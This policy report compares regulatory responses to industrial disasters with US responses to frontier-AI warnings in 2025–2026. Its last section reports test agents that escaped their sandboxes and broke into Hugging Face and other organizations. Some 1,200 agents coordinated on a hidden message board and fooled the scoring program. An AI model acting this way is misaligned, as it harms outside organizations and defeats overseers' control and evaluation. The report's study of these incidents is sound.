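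President Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in June 1938. In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, Carpenter and Sin (2007) use the Act to test what they call the tragedy narrative, in which a dramatic event angers the public and politicians respond with regulation. They complain that scholars had repeated this explanation so often that hardly anyone had examined it.

In *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, Cavers gives good reasons to doubt the simple version. Cavers, who helped draft the original bill, admitted his bias. He had seldom doubted that some law would pass, and he thought the public knew almost nothing about the bill, which the New York Times had put on its front page only once, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries.

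But Cavers attributed one new section directly to the deaths. It required the seller of a new drug to submit evidence of its safety and wait 60 days, during which the government could refuse permission. He thought the poisonings could well have happened even under the earlier drafts, which kept the FDA to its existing role of catching offenders afterwards.

Companies and farmers still won concessions after the deaths. Congress left the advertising of medicines to the Federal Trade Commission, whose penalties Cavers considered too weak to deter anyone. Apple growers, who feared limits on pesticide residues, got a special procedure for challenging regulations in court, although the final text weakened it.

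The 1938 Act also did not require proof that a drug worked. Congress added that requirement in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused thousands of severe birth defects abroad. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had used the 1938 Act to keep thalidomide off the American market. Congress again passed a bill that was already pending, so its main new requirement concerned effectiveness, although the problem with thalidomide had been safety. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the change had cut the number of new drugs by more than half. Other researchers dispute how much of the fall the law caused. Patients who go without a useful drug rarely know it, so no accident draws attention to them.

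### Aviation and near-miss reports

American aviation regulation began with industry support. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), industry leaders championed the Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they thought aviation needed federal safety standards to reach its commercial potential. Accidents drove many later changes. After two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, killing 128 people, Congress created what is now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 1958.

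On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) learned that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake about six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had told the other airlines.

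The FAA set up a reporting programme for near misses in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which had no such power, began receiving the reports instead. NASA removes names before sharing the reports. The FAA generally waives penalties for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents. By 2019 the system was receiving about 100,000 reports a year.

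Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports does not show how often a problem occurs. Voluntary reporting also doesn't help much with faults that pilots cannot see. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia after new flight-control software acted on a faulty sensor reading. In an internal analysis later released by a House committee, the FAA estimated that without a fix there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and a second one crashed in Ethiopia less than five months after the first. The two crashes killed 346 people. The FAA had delegated much of the original safety certification to Boeing employees.

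### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water through a valve that had stuck open. Operators misread their instruments and reduced the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Little radiation escaped. As with the TWA crash, a near miss had come first. In 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had made a similar mistake, but the reactor was running at low power and suffered no damage. An engineer at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, urged the company to warn its other customers, but it had not done so before the accident.

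President Carter appointed a commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny. The commission could compel witnesses to testify, and it reported within seven months. It concluded that the main problems lay with people and organizations rather than equipment, and it criticized both the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the plant's owner. The NRC could already impose conditions on plants or shut them down, and it used that power to require better operator training, control rooms and emergency plans across the industry.

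The companies that owned reactors also founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations before the end of 1979. Its teams, which include staff from other companies, inspect each plant and circulate lessons from minor failures. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees explained that competitors agreed to this because another serious accident anywhere could have ended the business for all of them.

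These reforms dealt with operators and emergencies better than with the slow decay of equipment. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the site of the 1977 near miss, found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. NRC staff had prepared an order to close the plant for inspection, but the agency let it run several weeks longer at the owner's request.

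### Cybersecurity after SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline

In December 2020 a security company discovered that Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in updates to network software made by SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers had installed the updates, and the White House later said the hackers had gone on to compromise nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. In May 2021 criminals attacked the computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carried about 45% of the fuel used on the East Coast. The company shut the pipeline for several days and paid a ransom of $4.4 million.

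President Biden signed an executive order five days after the pipeline attack, but officials had been drafting it since SolarWinds, and it mainly covered federal agencies and the companies that sell them software. Within weeks, the Transportation Security Administration issued the first mandatory cybersecurity rules for pipelines. It could act quickly because Congress had given it emergency powers over transport, including pipelines, after September 11. The Environmental Protection Agency had no such clear authority over the cybersecurity of water systems. When it tried to impose a cybersecurity requirement under an older drinking-water law in 2023, several states and water associations sued, and it withdrew the requirement.

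In March 2022 Congress passed a broader law that would require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. A federal commission had recommended such a law in March 2020, before the SolarWinds breach was discovered. But the duty to report depended on regulations, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency missed its October 2025 deadline for finishing them. More than four years after the pipeline attack, most of the companies the law was meant to cover still had no duty to report under it.

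Biden's order also created a Cyber Safety Review Board, modelled on the NTSB, and directed it to review the SolarWinds attack first. The board never published that review. It could not compel anyone to give evidence, and some of its members worked for technology companies. Its 2024 report on a break-in at Microsoft was still sharply critical of the company, so a weak board can do useful work. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into telephone networks.

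### The ozone treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Ozone blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and international talks on a treaty began in 1982. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol.

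The ozone hole was a warning in this report's sense, so the treaty did not come from foresight alone. But governments had begun the work before the discovery. Scientists did not confirm that CFCs caused the hole until after the signing, and Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the hole had played little part in the talks for that reason.

The first version of the Montreal Protocol was modest. It required industrial countries to halve their consumption of five CFCs by the late 1990s and to freeze consumption of three related chemicals. Its provision for change mattered more. Panels of experts review the science at least every four years, and member countries can then tighten the limits on chemicals already covered without ratifying a new treaty. By 1992 they had agreed to end almost all CFC production in industrial countries by 1996. A 2009 simulation by Newman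 and colleagues suggested that without controls, about two-thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065.

The original Montreal Protocol did not cover several ozone-depleting chemicals that governments added later. It also encouraged substitutes that do not harm ozone but warm the climate, and governments did not agree to limit those until 2016. In 2018, scientists found from air samples that someone was again producing a banned CFC, and later measurements traced much of it to eastern China.

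### What made some responses broad

After the 1937 poisonings, Congress required safety evidence for every new drug instead of banning only the solvent that had killed people, so the law still worked against thalidomide, which was invented later. Near-miss reporting in aviation was similarly broad because pilots can report any hazard. The pipeline rules were narrower and did nothing to protect water systems.

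The table compares three conditions that could explain the differences. For the ozone treaty, the delay runs from the first scientific warning.

| Case | Delay before the first new rule or body | Was a draft ready? | Was there an independent investigation? | Was there a regulator with standing powers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, 1937 | 8 months | Yes, but without the section on new drugs | No; the FDA investigated and also wanted the law | Yes, but with weak powers |
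| Aviation, 1974 | 5 months; 16 for NASA's version | Partly; United had its own scheme | Yes, by a permanent body | Yes |
| Nuclear power, 1979 | 9 months for the industry's institute | No | Yes, by a temporary commission | Yes |
| Cybersecurity, 2021 | 5 days for the order; 10 months for the statute | Yes | Only a weak one | In some sectors |
| Ozone | 4 years for the US ban; 13 for the treaty | Yes, in outline | Yes, by scientists | Partly; member countries can tighten limits |

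A bill drafted before a crisis gives legislators something to pass while they are willing to act, but it may not determine what they pass. The most important section of the 1938 Act was in none of the earlier bills, which is evidence against gabsherm's claim that earlier proposals determine almost all of a crisis law. The 1962 law fits that claim much better. Drafters can prepare for both possibilities by writing a broad bill to which Congress can add a section.

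Independent investigators matter most when the regulator or the industry shares the blame. Kemeny's commission could criticize the NRC in ways the NRC was unlikely to criticize itself. Balleisen suggested that governments consider permanent inquiry bodies, with later checks on whether anyone follows their recommendations. A permanent body also keeps its staff and methods between accidents, though the dismissal of the cyber board shows that such a body needs statutory protection.

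Standing powers seem to have had the clearest effect on speed, as the difference between pipelines and water shows. But they are not sufficient. The FAA had the power to ground the 737 MAX after the first crash and did not use it. Five cases are too few to say how much each condition contributes.

### How far the comparison holds for AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes researchers who apply nuclear safety rules to AI as quite optimistic about building on proven frameworks. Whether they are right depends on how often AI accidents happen and whether people can learn from them, which requires survivable losses, visible causes and time to correct mistakes.

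Minor AI incidents are common enough to supply plenty of evidence, as near misses do in aviation, but severe ones are rare. Severe accidents are also rare in nuclear power, so analysts had to estimate their likelihood from the failure of individual parts. A government-sponsored study found in 1975 that small leaks and human error contributed heavily to the risk of a meltdown, but regulators kept concentrating on large pipe breaks until the accident at Three Mile Island. AI developers and governments could likewise have good evidence of a danger and fail to act on it.

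The causes of AI incidents are harder to observe than those of accidents in other industries, but easier to test by experiment. Chemists needed only days to identify the poison in the elixir, and flight recorders often show why an aircraft crashed. Logs can show what an AI agent did, but the reason may remain unknown. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025), which proposes an AI reporting system based on these industries, notes that researchers could not yet reliably explain a model's output by examining its internal workings. But investigators can run the same model thousands of times with small changes to the situation, which they cannot do with a plane crash. They can do this only if the developer has kept the weights and logs, and a model that recognizes a test may not repeat what it did.

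The speed of change is a more serious difference. Airliners and reactors stay in service for decades, so a lesson from one accident protects users of the same machines for years. Developers replace leading AI models within months, so lessons about one model's training may be out of date before they become rules, even if a legislature acts as quickly as Congress did in 1938. Lessons about what agents can access, who monitors them and how quickly staff can stop them should last longer, because several generations of models can run under the same controls.

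Accident investigation helps least with an engineered epidemic or a permanent loss of control, so the ozone treaty is the more relevant precedent for those risks. Governments acted on calculations and measurements while most of the harm was still avoidable, and they could tighten the rules as evidence improved.

But CFCs were easier to control than AI in two respects. Chemical companies could develop substitutes that did most of the same jobs, whereas an AI developer that gives up a dangerous capability may lose a valuable product. Scientists could also detect a banned gas by sampling the air far from the factory that made it, while outsiders have no comparable way to check how developers use AI systems internally.

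## How governments responded to warnings: new capabilities, rival models and diverted chips

The ozone treaty grew out of warnings, and the US government has had several about frontier AI since January 2025. The four that changed policy concerned a strong Chinese model, an American model with exceptional hacking skill, AI chips that a data-centre company may have diverted to China, and mathematical discoveries that could weaken encryption.

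The delays given here run from the day a warning became public, because officials rarely disclose when they first knew. A government that had already known for months will therefore look faster than it was.

### DeepSeek and distillation

On 20 January 2025, the day of President Trump's inauguration, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that nearly matched the best American models, and published its weights. Trump called the release a wake-up call. Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said it had surprised American intelligence agencies, according to the Hindustan Times' *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models*.

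Governments reacted first to DeepSeek's app, which sends whatever users type to servers in China. Texas banned it from state devices on 31 January, 11 days after the release, and Australia, New York and Virginia announced similar bans within two weeks. The bans addressed a real danger, that officials would paste confidential documents into the app, but they didn't restrict the model itself. Anyone could still download the weights and remove the safeguards, and a supplier could build the model into software that an agency then bought.

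Representative Josh Gottheimer's China FIREWALL Act would ban Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them, MeriTalk reports. He formally introduced the bill on 1 October 2026, 619 days after DeepSeek's R1 came out.

In a separate dispute over how DeepSeek had built its model, OpenAI said in late January 2025 that it had evidence of distillation. In distillation, an imitator sends a leading model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The imitator doesn't need access to the leading model's weights, so securing them doesn't prevent distillation. It can also use ordinary customer accounts, and if it spreads its questions over several developers' models, each developer may see too few to recognize the pattern.

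Developers could share information about threats, but competitors who coordinate risk breaking antitrust law. On 23 July 2026, 549 days after R1's release, members of both parties introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act to remove that risk. Senator Adam Schiff's office says in *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026) that the bill would let companies share information if their only purpose was to prevent, investigate or reduce an AI security risk. Companies could also agree to delay or limit the release of a high-risk model after giving written notice. The attorney general could ask a court to stop anyone who abused the exemption.

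The permission to delay releases goes well beyond distillation. If several developers found that their next models could help someone make a pathogen, they could agree to hold the models back together, so that none would lose customers to the others by being careful. Companies that simply wanted to compete less could also use such an agreement as cover, which is a good reason for the court remedy. But the bill would not require anyone to share a warning or delay a model.

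### Mythos and the order of 2 June

The warning about hacking came from Anthropic and concerned its own model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, and Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, 56 days later. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, after inviting AI executives to the signing.

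Much of the White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns defence. Agencies had 30 days to begin strengthening federal systems and to help organizations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools. The Treasury also had 30 days to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators. Its members would coordinate their searches for software flaws, confirm what they found and decide which repairs to distribute first. The clearinghouse may have been the order's most useful measure, because a model like Mythos can find flaws faster than people can fix them.

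The order gave agencies 60 days to create classified tests of new models' cyber skills. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Keeping the tests secret makes it harder for developers to train their models to pass them, but it also prevents outside researchers from checking whether the tests measure the right things.

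The rest of the process is voluntary. A developer can ask whether a model still in development qualifies as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. These partners use the model to find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure. This limited release may come well before the public one.

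Trump also included a clause stating that nothing in the section on new models authorizes a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. Officials therefore cannot base a licensing scheme on that section, but the clause does not take away powers that Congress has granted in other laws.

The order leaves out most risks other than hacking. It would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking. It does not require developers to secure their model weights or to submit models they use only internally. It directs prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, which is little help when an agent breaks in without anyone's instructions.

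### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic said it therefore had to turn the models off for everyone, presumably because it could not check every user's nationality.

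The government did not publish or explain the directive. According to Anthropic, officials were worried about reported "jailbreaks", ways of getting a model to ignore its safety restrictions. Anthropic considered these weaknesses minor and said other companies' models shared them. Outsiders could not tell who was right without the government's evidence.

The directive's legal basis was probably the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Under that law, Commerce can tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Commerce had often sent such letters to chip companies about particular Chinese customers, but a letter covering every foreigner was unprecedented. According to Digital Policy Alert, Commerce withdrew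 the directive on 30 June, so the suspension lasted 18 days.

If the jailbreaks were as dangerous as officials apparently believed, Commerce deserves credit for acting quickly. But a ban based on nationality is a strange remedy, since an American criminal could use the same jailbreaks. The ban also took the models away from people who were using them to repair software.

On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked the company to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. It was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, calling the limited release a "short-term step" towards broader release, in a statement quoted in *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*.

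By 8 July the Trump administration had lifted its restrictions on GPT 5.6. In Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), a White House official denied that the government had approved anything, because "no such permission is required or granted". The official also said that Trump's order bars mandatory licensing, which overstates the order's clause on licensing.

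### Whether voluntary testing became a licence

Lee (2026) had already reached the opposite conclusion on 29 June in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, also considers the government's practice equivalent to licensing, because officials set the standards, choose who gets early access, and have a say in when the public gets a model. It objects that the president has taken this power without Congress and could use it against companies he dislikes.

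That fear has some basis. The Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and some observers suspected that the Fable 5 directive was aimed at the company. The request to OpenAI makes this less likely, although it was milder than the ban imposed on Anthropic.

The order required no permission, as the White House official correctly said. But OpenAI had good reason to agree when officials asked for a delay, because it had just seen the government force a competitor's two best models off the market. A company in that position may be worse off than one that needs a formal licence. OpenAI and Anthropic had none of the protections that a licensing law would normally provide: published criteria, a deadline for the decision, and reasons and a way to appeal for rejected applicants.

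Agencies finished the voluntary framework in August, but the White House reviewed it with the largest developers and refused to publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports critics' concern that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. Secrecy also makes it hard to tell how close later practice has come to required approval. In November Gottheimer was still campaigning for a law to make government reviews mandatory, which suggests he did not think they already were. At most, the public record supports the conclusion that a large developer takes a serious risk if it releases a powerful model over the government's objections, even though no statute requires approval.

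### Nvidia, Megaspeed and rented chips

Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialized chips. The American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones, and the US government restricts their sale to Chinese companies. Since October 2023 the restrictions have also covered chips sent to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that this rule did not state whether a Chinese company could rent time on chips in somebody else's data centre. Data centres in Southeast Asia grew quickly, and analysts regularly listed Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand among the top ten importers of AI chips.

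The Biden administration issued a much broader regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, a week before it left office in January 2025. The rule sorted countries into tiers and tightened controls on chip exports worldwide. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI And Controls On Advanced Computing* (2025), it also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and it took 18 months to issue a replacement.

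On 29 October 2026 the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive of Megaspeed was a Chinese intelligence asset. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, already faced allegations that it had helped supply restricted chips to China. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule on remote access to chips on 16 November, and on 23 November it added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List. Foreign organizations on the list cannot receive specified American goods without a licence.

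Under the interim rule, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre they know will give a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it handles. That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, far fewer than developers use to train a frontier model. The rule adds together the computing power of data centres that share work, so a customer cannot avoid the limit by splitting a job between them.

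The rule also applies after a sale. A data centre that was already renting out more than the limit has 90 days to get a licence or stop. Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence too, unless the user is American-owned and the parties file monthly reports.

Officials are unlikely to have written the 132-page rule in 18 days, and lawyers had long expected it. Commerce's announcement described it as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as a sign that agencies had disagreed about whether to issue the rule. The Megaspeed story may have ended that disagreement.

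The 18 days also leave out a longer delay, because the government had suspected Megaspeed for about a year before putting it on the Entity List. Commerce agents had investigated the company for suspected smuggling for months, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them and the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

The rule's legal basis is uncertain. Commerce used to advise companies that renting out computing power was not subject to its regulations, and it had supported a bill to expand its authority over remote access. It now claims that the 2023 rule prohibited such rentals all along. Data-centre operators who relied on the old advice can reasonably call this unfair, and Commerce's support for the bill makes it easier to argue that it lacked the authority.

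Some gaps remain. When Commerce replaced the Diffusion Rule, it removed the licence requirement for model weights. By May 2026 it had also licensed the direct sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted shipments to China of the H200, the main chip involved.

Many members of Congress want limits that an administration cannot lift by itself. They have proposed adding parts of four chip bills to the annual defence authorization act, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. One of the four, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China and providing remote access to them. The Republican speaker of the House and the Democratic leader supported including chip restrictions, but lawmakers were still circulating drafts at the start of December.

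### Discoveries that could weaken encryption

Encryption depends on mathematical problems that nobody can solve in a useful amount of time. A large quantum computer, which nobody has yet built, could solve the problems behind the most common methods. Governments have therefore begun to replace those methods with "post-quantum" ones based on other problems. An AI model might also find a mathematical shortcut that works on ordinary computers.

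On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published research in which an unreleased version of Claude found a new approach to some of the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards. Anthropic said the method did not break either standard in practice, but that the company was now somewhat less confident in their long-term security. Outside cryptographers were less worried, and Noah Stephens-Davidowitz of Cornell said an attack would need computing resources far beyond what is realistic, according to the Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns*.

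Two days later the NSA called on operators of sensitive military and intelligence networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption. It said AI companies had privately disclosed weaknesses in current encryption methods. A US official told the Wall Street Journal that these were not the findings Anthropic had published. The official would not name the companies, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI answered the Journal's questions. The Hindustan Times carried the Journal's report as *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

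On the same day, the NSA, the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a much milder joint statement. They had consulted the companies and saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to the encryption affected. The White House repeated that assessment on 3 December (CNA, 2026). The two messages caused confusion, and Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts said there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption.

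The messages are compatible, because some secrets have to last much longer than others. A spy service can copy encrypted files today and keep them until it is able to read them. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the resulting danger as a simple inequality. Data are at risk if

x + y > z

where x is the number of years they must stay secret, y is the number of years needed to replace the encryption, and z is the number of years until somebody can break it. Suppose replacement takes five years and a break is 15 years away. The identity of an agent who needs 30 years of protection is already at risk, since 35 is more than 15. A business plan that will be worthless in three years is safe. If AI shortens z, the owners of long-lived secrets have to hurry first, and they are the people the NSA was addressing.

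In its guidance, the NSA told operators to list every place where they use vulnerable encryption, plan replacements for equipment they cannot update, and buy systems that can switch encryption methods later. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agency also asked operators to remove several unapproved methods, including some that websites commonly use.

This was advice, but binding deadlines were already in place. New purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant encryption from 1 January 2027. In June 2026 Trump had signed Executive Order 14412, which moved the deadline for federal systems from 2035 to 2030. The agencies therefore already had standards, dates and a list of affected systems when the AI discoveries arrived, although they had prepared them for the threat from quantum computers.

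Anthropic's findings complicate the plan because they concern the mathematics of the new methods. Daniele Micciancio of UC San Diego still advised against stopping, because older methods such as RSA are much easier for a quantum computer to break. Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT recommended combining several methods so that an attacker would have to break all of them.

Most private companies have no such deadline, though the June order should affect some of them by changing federal purchasing. The government also relied on AI companies to disclose what they had found. It did not announce a requirement to report such discoveries or limits on who may use a model that can make them.

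### Speed, breadth and durability

The table sets the main responses side by side.

| Warning | Response | Delay in days | Binding? | Main risks left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's R1 model | First state device ban (Texas) | 11 | Yes, on state bodies | Distillation; misuse of the open weights |
| DeepSeek's R1 model | Information-sharing bill | 549 | No | Covers many risks, but only by permitting cooperation |
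| Mythos Preview | Order of 2 June | 56 | On agencies, not on developers | Biological weapons; theft of weights; internal deployment |
| Reported jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Commerce directive | Not public | Yes | Misuse by Americans; other developers' models |
| Megaspeed report | Interim rule on remote access | 18 | Yes | Theft of weights; distillation |
| Megaspeed report | Entity List additions | 25 | Yes | Companies not yet identified |
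| AI companies' private disclosures about encryption | NSA advisory | Not public | Only through earlier deadlines | Most private systems; access to the models |

Officials acted quickly when they already had the necessary powers, as with the pipeline rules of 2021. Texas controlled its own devices, and Commerce had an export law. Responses that required Congress to act took far longer. How quickly the NSA acted is unknown because the date of the companies' private disclosures is not public, but the agency could build on a replacement programme already under way. The Fable 5 directive, however, shows the risk of powers without published criteria, because officials used a law meant for exports to deal with a flaw in a model's safeguards.

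People who prefer to deal with threats one at a time can find much to like in this record. Officials usually acted within weeks, and none of the warnings had turned into a known catastrophe. Owners of important software got help and, in some cases, early access to the best tools for repairing it. The two restrictions on models lasted only 18 days and about two weeks, so if they were mistakes, the government reversed them quickly. A permanent licensing law passed in the alarm over Mythos might have done more damage than either restriction.

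Coverage was much weaker. If the first alarming model of 2026 had been skilled in biology, the order of 2 June would surely have relied on different tests and given the decision to someone other than the director of the NSA. The order therefore fails the rough check of whether a policy would look much the same after a different incident. The security of model weights suffered most from this approach. None of the four warnings was about stolen weights, none of the responses required developers to protect weights better, and Commerce dropped an existing export control on weights while it was dealing with chips.

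Broad rules can be short-lived too. The Diffusion Rule, which covered chips and model weights worldwide, lasted about four months before a new administration stopped enforcing it. The encryption programme has lasted longer. Biden set its 2035 goal in 2022, and Trump kept the programme and brought the deadline forward by five years. It probably helped that the programme had firm technical standards and that most early work fell on federal agencies and their suppliers, whereas the Diffusion Rule restricted sales by some of America's most valuable companies.

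## How governments responded when AI agents broke into real systems

In July 2026, governments learned that AI agents being tested had broken into another company's computers without being told to attack it. The warnings about Mythos, chips and encryption had concerned possible future harm.

### The incidents

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. On 16 July it announced that it had caught and contained an attack by "an autonomous AI agent" and had reported it to law enforcement. It did not know who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI said its own models had carried out the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

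OpenAI published more detail in August. According to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had been running internal tests of its models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards. The models reached the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research network and Hugging Face's systems. The model mainly responsible was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, part of the series that the White House had asked OpenAI in June to hold back. But the model responsible existed only inside the company, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls it a prototype "not intended for release".

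OpenAI let in investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two outside organizations that study dangerous behaviour in AI models. After six days on the company's premises, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents had coordinated the attack on an unauthorized message board. Greenblatt (2026) wrote in a summary that about 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July and put days of work into tricking the program that scored the test.

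Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed, or did not act on, several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during tests that its staff had set up wrongly. The tests went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic later reported a fourth case, and Meta disclosed an incident of its own.

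Another OpenAI agent got into the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Neal Swaelens, who runs Manifold Security, complained to Infosecurity Magazine that it took months for anyone to detect and disclose the intrusion. In October, a State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications while it was being tested (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*).

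None of these incidents is publicly known to have killed anyone or caused very large losses. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, called the Hugging Face breach a "warning shot" and urged Congress to question the whole industry about it. Anthropic's disclosure supports that advice because it revealed that a second company had suffered similar failures months earlier without the public knowing.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

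U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. They could move quickly because they already had a draft. The text on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack.

The bill would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days to write rules for the largest AI companies. Each company would have to keep the technical ability to suspend suspicious accounts, cut off users and stop its model from running. It would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it.

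DHS would have to consider including graduated measures in the rules. A company might slow a model down, disable one of its capabilities or move customers to an earlier version before shutting anything off. DHS would also have to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, since it might do more harm than the original fault to a hospital or power company that relied on the model.

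After a covered incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to take proportionate action, up to a complete shutdown. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records for investigators.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the request would not suspend the order. If the Secretary did not decide within five days, the request would be treated as denied. The company could also appeal to a federal appeals court within 60 days. This is considerably more protection than Anthropic had in June, when Commerce forced two of its models off the market without publishing its reasons.

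The maximum fine would be $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A month of defiance could cost $600 million, enough to matter even to a large company.

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on 3 January. His chances of passing it may improve after that, because Democrats will control the House and have elected him to their fourth-highest post there.

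### Whether the Act would have covered the breach

In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the sponsors say their bill addresses the problems behind the Hugging Face breach and the suspension of Fable 5. Broadband Breakfast doubts that the bill would cover a breach that began in an internal test. Determining who is right requires checking the bill's definitions one by one.

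The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. If renting one advanced chip costs $2.50 an hour, the threshold is 40 million chip-hours, or 20,000 chips running for about 83 days. OpenAI has not published what the prototype cost. Bengio and colleagues' estimate of hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading system and the comparison to GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that the prototype cost more than $100 million.

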